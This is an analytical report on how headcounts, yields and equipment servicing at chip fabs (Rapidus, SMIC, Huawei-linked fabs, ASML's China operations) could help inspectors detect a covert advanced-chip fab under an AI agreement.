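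Not all the work in a fab shrinks with the number of wafers. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that each wafer goes through an ion implanter 30 times and that one implanter can handle 60,000 passes a month. A fab making 20,000 wafers a month then needs ten implanters. At 1,200 wafers it needs one, which is busy 60 percent of the time. At 120 wafers it still needs one, which is idle 94 percent of the time. Cutting output from 20,000 wafers to 120, a factor of 167, therefore cuts the number of implanters only by a factor of ten.

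The process engineer's job shrinks even less. There are still 30 implantation steps, each with its own dose, energy and angle, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the wafer. Problems may even be harder to solve in a fab that makes fewer wafers, because it has less data and fewer wafers to spare for experiments. Someone also has to know how to repair the only implanter, and the whole line would stop if it broke down, while a fab with ten could keep running on nine. The same is true of every other type of step.

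A simple formula that allows for this is

staff = F + v × W

where W is the number of wafers per month in thousands, v is the number of workers that each additional thousand requires, and F is the fixed staff, which the fab needs however few wafers it makes. Dividing staff by output amounts to assuming that F is zero. The table starts from 3,500 workers at 20,000 wafers a month and tries three values for the fixed share.

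| Wafers per month | No fixed staff | 10% fixed (350) | 30% fixed (1,050) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 6,100 | 1,070 | 1,310 | 1,800 |
| 1,200 | 210 | 540 | 1,200 |
| 120 | 21 | 370 | 1,060 |

The staff of a small fab depends mostly on the fixed share. If that share is 10 percent, cutting output from 1,200 wafers a month to 120 reduces the staff by less than a third. If it is 30 percent, the same cut reduces the staff by only about one in nine. In that case, a state that made a tenth as many chips would be almost as easy to detect by counting its engineers.

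Arizona's figures can't show what share of the staff is fixed, because TSMC has never run the site as a small fab. A line built to be small, such as the one Rapidus runs in Hokkaido, is better evidence. A covert fab could also do without some of TSMC's fixed staff. TSMC makes chips for several companies, each of which has to qualify its own designs on the line, while a covert fab could make one chip for one customer and would have little use for a sales or recruitment office.

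A small fab has fewer machines for technicians to look after but just as many steps for process and integration engineers to manage, so engineers would probably make up a larger share of its staff than the 39 to 50 percent estimated for large fabs. Engineers are also the easiest staff to trace through workforce accounting.

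## Rapidus in Hokkaido: a small advanced line started from nothing

Rapidus is a Japanese company trying to make 2 nm chips, the most advanced class now in production, at a new fab in Chitose, Hokkaido. When it began in August 2022, it had no fab, no process and almost no staff. Unlike TSMC's Arizona fab, it had no parent company to lend it a thousand engineers. Its line is still small, which makes it the closest publicly known example of the kind of fab a state might try to hide. It has not yet made a chip for sale.

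### Who works there

Fourteen semiconductor experts founded Rapidus, according to LaPedus's (2025) interview with the head of its American subsidiary. The company had more than 200 employees when it broke ground in September 2023 (eeNews Europe, *Rapidus breaks ground on 2nm fab, goes on hiring spree*) and about 250 that November (Reuters, *Rapidus hunts for engineers to help Japan regain faded chip glory*). A personnel manager told the Government of Japan (2024) that another 20 to 30 people were joining every month.

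Consistent with that pace, chief executive Atsuyoshi Koike put the staff at about 700 in March 2025, of whom about 300 worked at the factory (interview in Asia Business Daily, *Japanese Rapidus*). The latest official figure, from Japan's industry ministry, is more than 1,000 regular employees in December 2025 (METI, *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について*, 2026). By then, about 950 people worked for Rapidus in Hokkaido, including agency staff.

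| Date | Staff | State of the fab |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 14 founders | No site |
| November 2023 | 250 | Foundations under way |
| December 2024 | 600 (interpolated) | First EUV machine arrives |
| March 2025 | 700, with 300 at the factory | Pilot line about to start |
| December 2025 | Over 1,000 | Transistors work |
| December 2026 | 1,400 (extrapolated) | No chips for sale |

The last row assumes Rapidus kept hiring at its 2025 pace of about 33 people a month, so it could easily be off by a couple of hundred people.

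Rapidus doesn't publish how many of these people are engineers. In 2024 the Japanese government expected the plant to involve several hundred engineers from Japan and abroad. CSET puts the share of engineers at American fabs and TSMC at 39 to 50 percent, which would mean about 400 to 500 of Rapidus's first 1,000 employees. The true number is probably higher, because a company still developing its process needs engineers more than operators.

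Many of the recruits are experienced engineers. Japan's share of the world chip market has fallen from about half in the 1980s to about a tenth now, so Rapidus had plenty of experienced people to look for, though few had worked on anything like a 2 nm process. It sought engineers who had developed chips at large electronics companies, according to Lu in *Japan's Rapidus to have 100 engineers in IBM facility by summer*. Its chairman told Reuters that it also drew up a list of Japanese engineers who had left to work abroad, and some of them came back.

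Rapidus's engineers learned the process from IBM, which had made the first 2 nm test chip at its laboratory in Albany, New York, in 2021. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Step Aside"... 100 Nippon Rapids Employees Dispatched to IBM Lab* reports that seven engineers went there in April 2023 and that a hundred were there by May 2024. Half of them worked on production processes. The laboratory has an experimental line, where they could practise finding the causes of low yield. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports, citing IBM, that more than 150 engineers in total went to Albany in 2023 and 2024, and that about 80 later returned to Chitose to transfer and tune the process. The 150 equal a fifth of Rapidus's workforce in March 2025.

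### Thirty-five months to a working transistor

Rapidus ordered its EUV lithography machine before it started construction, in the fiscal year that ended in March 2023, according to METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026). The machine arrived in December 2024. Rapidus finished the cleanroom that year, and on April 1, 2025 it exposed its first wafer with EUV light. The pilot line started the same month. Rapidus (2025) announced that it had connected more than 200 machines by June.

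*Up and Running with Rapidus* (Koike, 2025) reports that the first batch of wafers entered the line on June 16 and took 12 days and 19 hours to process. On July 10, exactly 35 months after the company was founded and 22 months after it broke ground, the engineers measured working transistors. The transistors are gate-all-around, meaning that the gate, the part that switches the current, wraps around thin sheets of silicon. They are harder to make than the transistors in a 7 nm-class chip such as Huawei's Ascend 910B.

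This was fast work for a new team, but a limited test. Koike's slides plot current against voltage in arbitrary units, so outsiders can't compare the transistors with TSMC's. The batch also went through the line faster than the 15 days Koike gives for a complete rush job, which suggests it skipped part of the sequence, perhaps most of the wiring.

Rapidus gets results sooner by processing one wafer at a time at every step, which is unusual. Most fabs do some steps, such as growing oxide in a furnace, on many wafers at once, and wafers wait while a batch fills up. According to Rapidus's own research, a wafer would normally take 50 days to go through the fab instead of 120. An integration engineer who waits for each result before starting the next trial could then run seven full trials a year instead of three. That would help a small staff, but the fab would need more machines for the same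 output.

### From transistors to chips

A processor also needs static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory built into the same die. One SRAM cell stores one bit and usually has six transistors, whose strengths have to match closely. An advanced chip has hundreds of millions of cells. If a chip has 300 million and one in a million fails, it has 300 bad cells. Designers add spare cells to replace the bad ones, but a poor process produces more bad cells than the spares can replace.

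Rapidus seems to be stuck on making SRAM. In November 2026, *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, carried a report in which unnamed insiders said the company could not yet make usable SRAM. It had needed stable production by the summer to stay on schedule, so it was at least months behind. The insiders also described problems with dust and particles in the cleanroom. Rapidus declined to discuss technical details, but pointed to a panel of outside experts that had found in September that its research was progressing. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, judges that turning the working transistors into memory cells is considerably harder than making the transistors was.

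On December 3 Rapidus postponed part of its production. Some chips should still enter mass production by March 2028, but the high-performance chips for AI data centres will wait until the year ending in March 2029 or later, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Rapidus blames customers, who keep asking for more. According to reporting by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, summarised in 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), Rapidus also has problems with its production technology, and its memory cells are improving too slowly. Both explanations may be true, but customers' requests would not explain particles in the cleanroom.

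Rapidus has published no yield figures. Its official plan, METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, says only that yield should be good enough to win customers by the start of mass production. When the first wafer appeared, heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* assumed that yield was still low and noted that early runs typically use small chips with simple SRAM cells. With one fatal defect per square centimetre, 82 percent of 20 mm² test chips would work, but only 0.13 percent of 665 mm² AI dies would, or one die per ten wafers. Allowing for clustered defects (α = 3) raises that to about two per wafer, still far too few to supply a data centre.

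Rapidus has not said how many wafers the pilot line processes. It plans to start mass production at about 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year, according to Tom's Hardware. A covert fab would need about 6,000 a month to make 500,000 H100e a year at a defect density of 0.2, so Rapidus's line would start at about fifty times the size of one built to make 10,000 H100e a year.

### Help that a covert fab would lack

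People who were not on Rapidus's payroll did much of the work. IBM supplied the basic process, the laboratory and the teachers, and sent about ten engineers to Hokkaido, according to TrendForce's *Japanese Semiconductor Manufacturer Races Toward 2nm, Backed by IBM* (2025). In 2026 TrendForce described IBM as overseeing the plant's core production systems. If a state instead copied a process from one of its declared fabs, the people who knew that process would have to leave the declared fab or work at both sites.

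The machines also came with suppliers' engineers. An ASML official said in 2023 that the company planned to station 40 to 50 engineers in Chitose (Nordot). They were to set up the EUV machine and then help maintain it, according to DIGITIMES. This one supplier's team would equal about 15 percent of the factory's own staff in March 2025. ASML has also advertised for someone in Chitose to install and repair its YieldStar measuring machines (*YS Field Service Engineer*). Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make etching and deposition machines, decided to open bases nearby, as did the Belgian research institute imec. By February 2026, METI had counted 51 chip-related companies that had decided to set up around Chitose. A covert fab would have to do much of these companies' work itself, a problem Chinese fabs already face.

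Rapidus could also buy and hire in the open. It announced a ceremony at the local airport to celebrate importing Japan's first EUV machine meant for mass production (Rapidus, 2024). Reuters named the engineers it interviewed there. The government has formally committed more than 2 trillion yen (about $13 billion), and Tom's Hardware puts the full cost of reaching stable 2 nm production at about 5 trillion yen. In February 2026, an average of 2,225 to 2,425 construction workers were on site each day, more than twice the company's own staff. Even at a smaller fab, the builders would probably outnumber the engineers for a year or two.

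### What a smaller fab could do without

A fab that sells no chips still has to employ its fixed staff, so Rapidus's headcount gives an idea of how large that staff is. Rapidus had 300 people at the factory in March 2025 and 1,000 employees in December 2025. Arizona's figures give similar numbers, 350 if a tenth of the staff is fixed and 1,050 if 30 percent is. The match is a coincidence of round numbers, but Rapidus's figures suggest a fixed staff in the hundreds, possibly up to a thousand.

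Neither 300 nor 1,000 is quite the right headcount for a covert fab. The 300 people who prepared the line to run had a lot of outside help, and the factory was hiring quickly when the first transistors worked that July. The staff of 1,000 had not produced a working memory cell, but many of them do work that a covert fab could skip. Rapidus has held talks with more than 60 possible customers and given rough prices to about ten. It is also writing design kits for outside companies, developing new packaging, and planning a 1.4 nm process to follow this one. A state making one 7 nm-class chip for itself would need none of that, and its transistor would be easier to make.

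Koike's target was about 1,000 people by the start of mass production. He may have meant only the factory, since the whole company passed that number almost two years early. A thousand factory staff for 6,000 wafers a month would be slightly fewer than Arizona's ratio implies, even assuming no fixed staff. That is optimistic for a new company, and Koike set the target before the line had processed its first batch.

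The schedule may matter to an inspectorate as much as the headcount. If Rapidus starts production by March 2028, its first employees will have been working on the fab since the company was founded more than five years earlier. A state with a proven process and spare machines could be quicker, but it would still have to take people out of other jobs long before it made any chips.

Governments run small secure fabs, but with much older technology. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, has one in its MESA complex in New Mexico, where it makes small numbers of radiation-resistant chips. Sandia planned the complex for about 650 people, but they include weapon designers and researchers, so the fab's own staff must be smaller. The fab uses 350 nm and 180 nm class silicon processes. The newer one was state of the art around 1999, about a dozen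 generations before the one Rapidus is attempting, and the chips it makes are useless for training large AI models. MESA is good evidence that a government can keep a low-volume fab running with a few hundred people, but making an AI chip takes many more steps and much tighter control of each.

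## SMIC and Huawei: advanced chips without the best machines

Rapidus has an EUV machine but no chips to sell. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading contract chipmaker, has made 7 nm-class chips since 2021 without EUV machines, which export controls have kept out of China. Its most important customer, the electronics company Huawei, uses the chips in phones and in its Ascend AI processors. Like SMIC, a covert fab would probably have to use DUV machines, which are older and far more common, because ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and inspectors could account for nearly every one.

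### Printing fine lines with coarse light

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens. Engineers measure the pattern by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next:

smallest pitch = 2 × k<sub>1</sub> × λ/NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k<sub>1</sub> depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and have an NA of 1.35, so the limit is 71.5 nm, or about 80 nm in practice.

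For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, which SMIC makes on N+3, its newest process, and measured its layers under an electron microscope. The lowest layer of wiring has a pitch of 32.5 nm, and the next two have pitches of 38 and 40 nm. The wires are far enough apart to print with a single DUV exposure, at about 80 nm, only from the fifth layer up.

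A fab can print finer lines by splitting the pattern between two photomasks. It prints and etches every other line, then prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The second exposure has to land exactly between the lines from the first. Suppose the lines are 20 nm wide and should be 20 nm apart. If the second exposure lands 4 nm too far to one side, the gaps alternate between 16 and 24 nm, and wires on either side of a narrow gap may short-circuit.

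SMIC's finest layers appear to use self-aligned patterning, which avoids this error. The machine prints a set of ridges 80 nm apart. A deposition machine covers them with a thin film, and an etching machine removes the film everywhere except on the sides of the ridges. Another etch removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls from each, so the walls are 40 nm apart. Repeating the process halves the pitch again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes its transistors' fins this way, halving a pitch of 128 nm twice to reach 32 nm.

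The spacing now depends on the thickness of the film and the evenness of the etch, and small errors in either leave lines of unequal width. On the Kirin's lowest wiring layer, the widths alternate between roughly 21.5 and 24 nm. Alignment still matters because further exposures have to cut the long, unbroken walls into separate wires, and each cut must hit the right line without damaging its neighbour.

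SMIC's N+3 process fits slightly more transistors per square millimetre than N6, a TSMC process of the same class whose wiring needs no quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner find that achieving this density requires more masks, makes SMIC's process more sensitive to misalignment and raises its costs. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, also reports longer manufacturing times, which make integration engineers wait longer for the result of each experiment.

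The extra steps also ruin more dies. If ten layers need ten extra steps each, a 500-step sequence grows to 600. If each step ruins one die in a thousand, the share that survives falls from 61 to 55 percent. Someone also has to write and maintain a recipe for each new step. Much of this work falls to the deposition and etching engineers, who have to use films and gases to do what an EUV machine can do with light.

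*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that by December 2024 SMIC had enough DUV machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month, counting both 14 nm and finer processes. SMIC was making only about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm because it lacked machines for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. CSIS names the shortage of inspection and measuring machines as one reason for SMIC's low yields.

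A covert fab could use SMIC's previous process, N+2, instead of N+3. The lowest wiring layer in N+2 had a pitch of about 40 nm, which double patterning can reach, and the process is good enough for the Ascend 910B. A fab using N+2 would need fewer patterning specialists than one using N+3, but still more than a fab of the same size with EUV.

### Liang Mong-song's team

SMIC learned much of this from people who had done similar work elsewhere. Its founder, Richard Chang, hired a team of TSMC engineers when he started the company in 2000, according to Verdict. By 2017 SMIC could make 28 nm chips, but Ameya360's *Leaker of TSMC Secrets Joins SMIC as Co-CEO* (2017) cites an analyst who said its 28 nm yields were lower than those of TSMC and UMC, another Taiwanese rival.

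The leaker in that headline is Liang Mong-song, a former head of research at TSMC. Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* reports that he left after TSMC passed him over for promotion. He formally joined Samsung in 2011 and helped it move directly from 28 nm to 14 nm. TSMC sued. It didn't convince the court that he had actively leaked its secrets, but the court barred him from working for Samsung until 2016. He joined SMIC in September 2017 and became co-chief executive the next month.

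| Milestone | Date | Time since Liang's arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 14 nm mass production | Late 2019 | About 2 years |
| First 7 nm-class production (N+1) | July 2021 | 3 years 10 months |
| N+2 chip in a Huawei phone | September 2023 | 6 years |
| N+3 chip in a Huawei phone | Late 2025 | About 8 years |

TSMC took about seven years to get from 28 nm to 7 nm, so this was fast, though SMIC already knew what had worked. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2020) said that Liang's contribution "directly resulted in the mass production of 14nm", and Clarke, in *SMIC doesn't know whether co-CEO will resign*, calls him largely responsible for it.

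The date for 7 nm makes SMIC look slightly faster than it was. The analysis firm TechInsights identified SMIC's first 7 nm-class chip in July 2022, in a Bitcoin-mining machine. Mining chips are small and repetitive and need very little SRAM, the kind of memory that Rapidus is struggling to make. SMIC's first 7 nm-class processor with a full set of memory did not go on sale until 2023, in a Huawei phone. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) puts SMIC by then five years behind TSMC, four behind Samsung and two behind Intel. A covert fab that developed its own process might therefore have its first working chips after four years but need six to make a useful AI processor.

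Wccftech reports that Liang brought 200 engineers with him from Samsung, but he apparently credited a much larger group with SMIC's progress. In December 2020 he offered to resign because SMIC had appointed a new vice-chairman without telling him, and a letter attributed to him circulated online. According to the letter, as quoted by the Chinese outlet 雷达财经, more than 2,000 engineers took SMIC through five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years.

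SMIC confirmed only that it knew Liang might resign (he later withdrew the threat), so the letter is not certain to be genuine. If Liang did write it, he felt slighted and had reason to exaggerate his achievements, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how many people helped him. If both numbers are roughly right, the newcomers were at most a tenth of the development staff. Some of the others had been at SMIC much longer, such as Wu Jingang, the vice-president of research who resigned in 2021 and had joined in 2001, according to Caixin's *Key Researcher Leaves Chinese Mainland's Leading Chipmaker* (2021).

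So the experienced core seems to have saved SMIC time without reducing the number of people it needed. Liang's group could tell a much larger staff which approaches were worth trying, but the staff still had to run the experiments. Rapidus did something similar when it sent 150 engineers to learn from IBM and then hired several hundred more.

The 2,000 developed several processes, and a covert fab would need only one, so it could do without many of them. If it copied a finished process, it would need people to transfer the recipes and adjust them to a new set of machines. SMIC is already passing on its processes this way. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed it to license N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong. This should make a third copy easier, since more people will have done such a transfer. It will also increase the number of engineers an inspectorate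 would have to follow.

The people at the core are also the hardest to hide. In September 2017 SMIC declined to confirm that Liang was working there, but DIGITIMES had already reported it from industry sources. Few engineers are that well known, but former colleagues would notice if a team of 200 all left Samsung or SMIC for the same place.

### How many wafers, and how many good dies

SMIC does not say how many advanced wafers it makes. CSIS got its figure of 20,000 a month from anonymous industry sources, who also said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, which tracks what Chinese fabs spend on machines, forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis called these numbers conservative.

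The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a much lower figure. Its sources said in February 2026 that China as a whole was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month, and aimed to reach 100,000 within one or two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Morgan Stanley, which estimated only the wafers used for AI chips, expected 7,000 a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend processors, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

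| Source | Wafers per month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 20,000 around the end of 2024 | SMIC's 7 nm production |
| Patel and colleagues | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below |
| Nikkei, via TrendForce | Under 20,000 in early 2026 | China's output at 7 nm and 5 nm |
| Morgan Stanley, via Wccftech | 7,000 in 2025 | SMIC's wafers for AI chips |

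Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Capacity is what the installed machines could process, and a fab may not yet have all of them working properly. But Nikkei and SemiAnalysis can both be right only if SMIC is leaving more than half its capacity idle. That is hard to reconcile with the shortage described in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). The evidence doesn't narrow the 2026 figure much further than 20,000 to 60,000, and the lower half of that range seems more likely.

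Huawei's chip sales don't show which estimate of SMIC's capacity is right, because either capacity would be enough to make the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, including 1.07 million of the new 950 series. Each 950 has two dies of about 400 mm². If SMIC's defect density is about 0.24 per cm² and a quarter of the chips fail in packaging, the 950s would take about 4,400 wafers a month. The rest are older 910Cs, and even if SMIC made all their dies too, the total would be only about 10,000 wafers a month. Since SMIC can make more wafers than the Ascend chips need, Patel and colleagues can say that memory, not SMIC, limits Ascend production even though fifteen other companies can't get enough wafers. Huawei has more influence over SMIC than any other customer, according to CSIS.

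The number of finished Ascends is a poor measure of what SMIC can do, because TSMC made many of the dies. Huawei ordered them through shell companies and received more than 2 million according to CSIS, or more than 2.9 million according to Patel and colleagues. At 0.32 H100e each, 2.9 million dies come to about 930,000 H100e, more than nine years' production from a covert fab making 100,000 H100e a year.

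Estimates of yield on the 910B's 665 mm² die vary by a factor of two. A source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 dies on each wafer, or 20 percent, were fully functional. The Financial Times reported 40 percent in February 2025, citing two anonymous people. CSIS's sources said this was wrong, and CSIS suggests that the figure may include dies that work at reduced performance. Morgan Stanley expected 30 percent by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that four in five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another AI chip company, fail.

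The yield formula turns each figure into a defect density and a number of wafers.

| Yield on the 910B die | Implied defects per cm² | Wafers per month for 100,000 H100e a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 1,600 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 1,100 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 810 |

The yield of SMIC's phone chips can be used to check estimates for the 910B. CSIS puts the phone chips' yield at between 50 and 70 percent. Epoch AI assumes 70 percent for a 137 mm² Kirin, which implies 0.26 defects per cm². At that density, about 18 percent of 910B dies would work. If the phone chips' yield were 50 percent, less than 4 percent would. So a 20 percent yield for the 910B is consistent with a good yield on phone chips, but 40 percent is difficult to explain unless it includes partly working dies. For comparison, CSIS gives a defect-free yield of 41.5 percent for Nvidia's AI chips, which had larger dies, at TSMC in 2020.

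SMIC's yield was 20 percent after more than three years of 7 nm production. CSIS points out that engineers improve yields by learning from the chips they make, so they learn slowly at a fab with low output. A covert fab starting 1,200 wafers a month would have about a sixteenth of the data SMIC had at 20,000. It might match SMIC's yield if it copied SMIC's settings, but would be unlikely to do better.

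Huawei seems to have accepted the defect rate and made its dies smaller. The 950's dies are about 40 percent smaller than the 910C's, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. At 0.24 defects per cm², about 38 percent of the smaller dies would work. Each working die provides about 0.25 H100e, so a wafer would provide 14 H100e instead of 5, and making 100,000 H100e a year would take about 600 wafers a month instead of 1,600. Part of the gain comes from the denser N+3 process and a better design.

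N+3 is newer than N+2 and may have more defects. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights expects N+3's yields on large dies to be too low for it to be a viable way to make AI chips for data centres. At 0.5 defects per cm², the wafers needed for 100,000 H100e a year would rise to about 1,700 a month. Production at that level of defects might well fail commercially, but a state evading an agreement would not need to make a profit.

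SMIC's headcount is less informative than its yields because most of its fabs make older kinds of chip, and its roughly 20,000 employees are spread across all of them. At TSMC Arizona's ratio of 175 workers per 1,000 monthly wafers, 20,000 advanced wafers a month would take 3,500 people and 45,000 would take 7,900. The true numbers could be higher, since SMIC lacks Arizona's EUV machines and needs extra patterning steps. Development engineers would add to the total. A covert fab that took 300 experienced people from this larger workforce would take about 3 to 6 percent of it, perhaps few enough for the declared fabs to manage without them.

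### Fabs under other names

Huawei has also been building its own fabs, mostly without its name on them. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, had warned that Huawei was acquiring and building chip plants under other companies' names. Huawei did this to get around the Entity List, the US government's list of companies that exporters may not sell to without a licence. Huawei is on the list, but a new company with a different name is not, at least until someone connects it to Huawei.

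Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) give the most detailed public account of the network in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*. They drew a family tree of companies that they believe Huawei controls, covering materials, machines, memory, processors and chip design, and compared it with the Entity List and satellite images. One image shows a company called Pengjin High-Tech building a cleanroom across the street from PXW (PengXinWei), which makes advanced processors. Pengjin says it makes chips from gallium nitride, a material used in power supplies and radios. PXW was on the Entity List but Pengjin was not, so Pengjin could import nearly any machine that PXW needed. Another image shows an unlisted fab belonging to a company called Pensun beside one of SMIC's.

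SMIC had a more direct arrangement. Patel and colleagues describe two of its buildings joined by a bridge, with an automatic track that carries wafers between them. One building was on the Entity List and the other could import machines freely, but in practice they were a single fab.

Spending on machines was the other large clue. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Huawei network bought almost no foreign chipmaking machines in 2022 but would spend $7.3 billion on them in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half came from American companies. Suppliers would notice a network spending that much, whatever names were on the orders.

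Pensun and another company, SiEn, told American suppliers that they would use their machines only for chips less advanced than 14 nm, and denied any affiliation with Huawei. Much of the equipment stood unused. CSIS, citing insiders, reports that SMIC agreed to buy it in late 2024 and moved it to its 7 nm fab in early 2025, along with machines from a Huawei fab in Dongguan. Some were still waiting to be installed when the insiders described the deal.

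The companies kept going after they were discovered. In 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, was investing in fabs "staffed by Huawei employees", and cited reports that the network might make more chips than SMIC by 2026. Those reports were too optimistic, since in February 2026 TrendForce described the Huawei-linked fabs as still preparing to make advanced chips, and PengXinWei as a base for research and pilot production. It also said that another company, Dongguan Guangmao, was aiming for processes finer than 10 nm.

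Outsiders identified all these fabs through their owners, buildings and purchases, and through people who talked. None of these accounts includes a count of the engineers. The outsiders' success is encouraging for detection in general, but Huawei's network was easy to find. Its companies were legally registered, bought machines from foreign suppliers and built next door to known fabs, because they only had to keep export officials in doubt. A state preparing to break an AI agreement could buy its machines years in advance, as SiEn and Pensun did, and would have more reason to keep the building away from other fabs.

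The use of other companies' names is a serious problem for workforce accounting. A national total would count an engineer on Pengjin's payroll as having a declared job in the chip industry even if she worked at the fab across the street, so she would not appear to be missing. To detect this, inspectors would have to count people site by site and check whether their skills fit the site's declared work. For example, a maker of gallium nitride chips has no obvious use for specialists in quadruple patterning. Inspectors would also need to check that people work where their employer says they do, which is difficult when a bridge connects two fabs.

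The dispute over SMIC's output suggests how much a declared industry could conceal from people who can't inspect it. Estimates of 20,000 and 45,000 wafers a month differ by 25,000, about twenty times what a fab making 100,000 H100e a year would need. At Arizona's ratio of workers to wafers, that difference is about 4,400 workers. Without declarations and inspections, a covert fab's whole staff could be hidden on SMIC's payroll, but those measures should narrow the gap a great deal.

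## Chinese fabs and ASML's service engineers: keeping machines running

A covert fab couldn't use the machine makers' service engineers without revealing its existence to their employers, so it would need its own engineers to do the same work. The hardest machines to maintain are probably the immersion scanners, the most advanced DUV lithography machines, which SMIC uses for its 7 nm-class chips. ASML makes most of them and employs engineers in China to keep them running.

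### What the engineers do

In an immersion scanner, a thin film of water fills the gap between the lens and the wafer. The mask and the wafer ride on separate stages that have to move exactly in step. Shen Bo, who runs ASML's business in China, says in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) that a lithography machine can process more than 300 wafers an hour. At that speed parts wear out and settings drift, but each pattern still has to land within a few nanometres of the one below it.

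During scheduled maintenance, engineers clean the machine, change filters and seals before they fail, and check that the water is free of bubbles and particles. Then they calibrate the machine by exposing test wafers, measuring how far each pattern is from where it should be, and adjusting the stages and lens until the errors are small enough. They also have to recalibrate after most repairs.

Cleaning alone can take a lot of time. The immersion hood, which holds the water in place, collects tiny fibres that can cause defects. *Strengthening our customers' trust*, an ASML staff text from about 2022, describes a TSMC fab that spent more than 300 hours a month cleaning its hoods. ASML's engineers developed a wafer that cleans the hood during production and deals with 80 percent of the contamination. A fab without ASML's help would have to find such remedies itself, with only a few machines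 to learn from.

Other jobs need parts that few companies can make. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, an ASML engineer replaces the scanner's laser when it wears out, and the new one usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The ultraviolet light also slowly damages the optics. Swapping a lens is difficult, and making one is much harder. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), a former White House official's testimony to Congress, says that a defect the size of a bacterium would destroy the image.

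Service engineers also install software updates and read the machine's fault records. ASML uses these records to predict failures, so that engineers can make repairs when they will disrupt production least.

ASML divides service work by experience. Its *Field Service Engineer*, an advertisement for an entry-level job, describes basic, predefined maintenance under supervision. Engineers with two or three years' experience do regular and irregular maintenance with much less supervision. Above them, the second-level engineer described in ASML's Guangzhou advertisement solves complex problems that the first level passes on. A fab that hired only first-level engineers could handle routine work but might be unable to fix an unusual failure.

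Engineers at Chinese fabs already know how to do some of the maintenance on ASML's machines. ASML has a DUV training centre in Shanghai where it teaches customers' engineers, as well as its own, to troubleshoot and maintain them.

### ASML's machines and people in China

About 350 immersion scanners are running in China, according to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an article by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography. ASML also services other machines there. Shen expected nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology (measuring) machines to be in place by the end of 2023, including many older and simpler ones.

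ASML had about 500 people in China in early 2018 and more than 1,600 by the end of 2023. Not all of them repair machines, since ASML also has three development centres there. According to *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year* (Liu, 2026), the company planned to recruit about 300 more people in 2026, including customer service, technical support and installation engineers.

Shen says customers often call ASML's employees at two or three in the morning. The engineers can respond quickly partly because ASML keeps spare parts nearby. It had 12 warehouses and logistics centres in China when Shen spoke in 2023. Worldwide, ASML meets more than 99 percent of requests for parts within 24 hours. A covert fab would have to keep its own stock of spare parts or wait for them to arrive.

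### Limits on servicing

The October 2022 US rules restricted Americans from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs. McGuire writes that all American companies stopped on-site and remote support there. The three main companies are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which makes inspection and measuring machines.

The Netherlands and Japan did not follow. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) cites an August 2024 Bloomberg report that the Dutch government planned to let ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines in China, and to supply parts for them, lapse at the end of that year. The licences may have lapsed, but McGuire wrote in November 2025 that allied companies still had people on site at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei.

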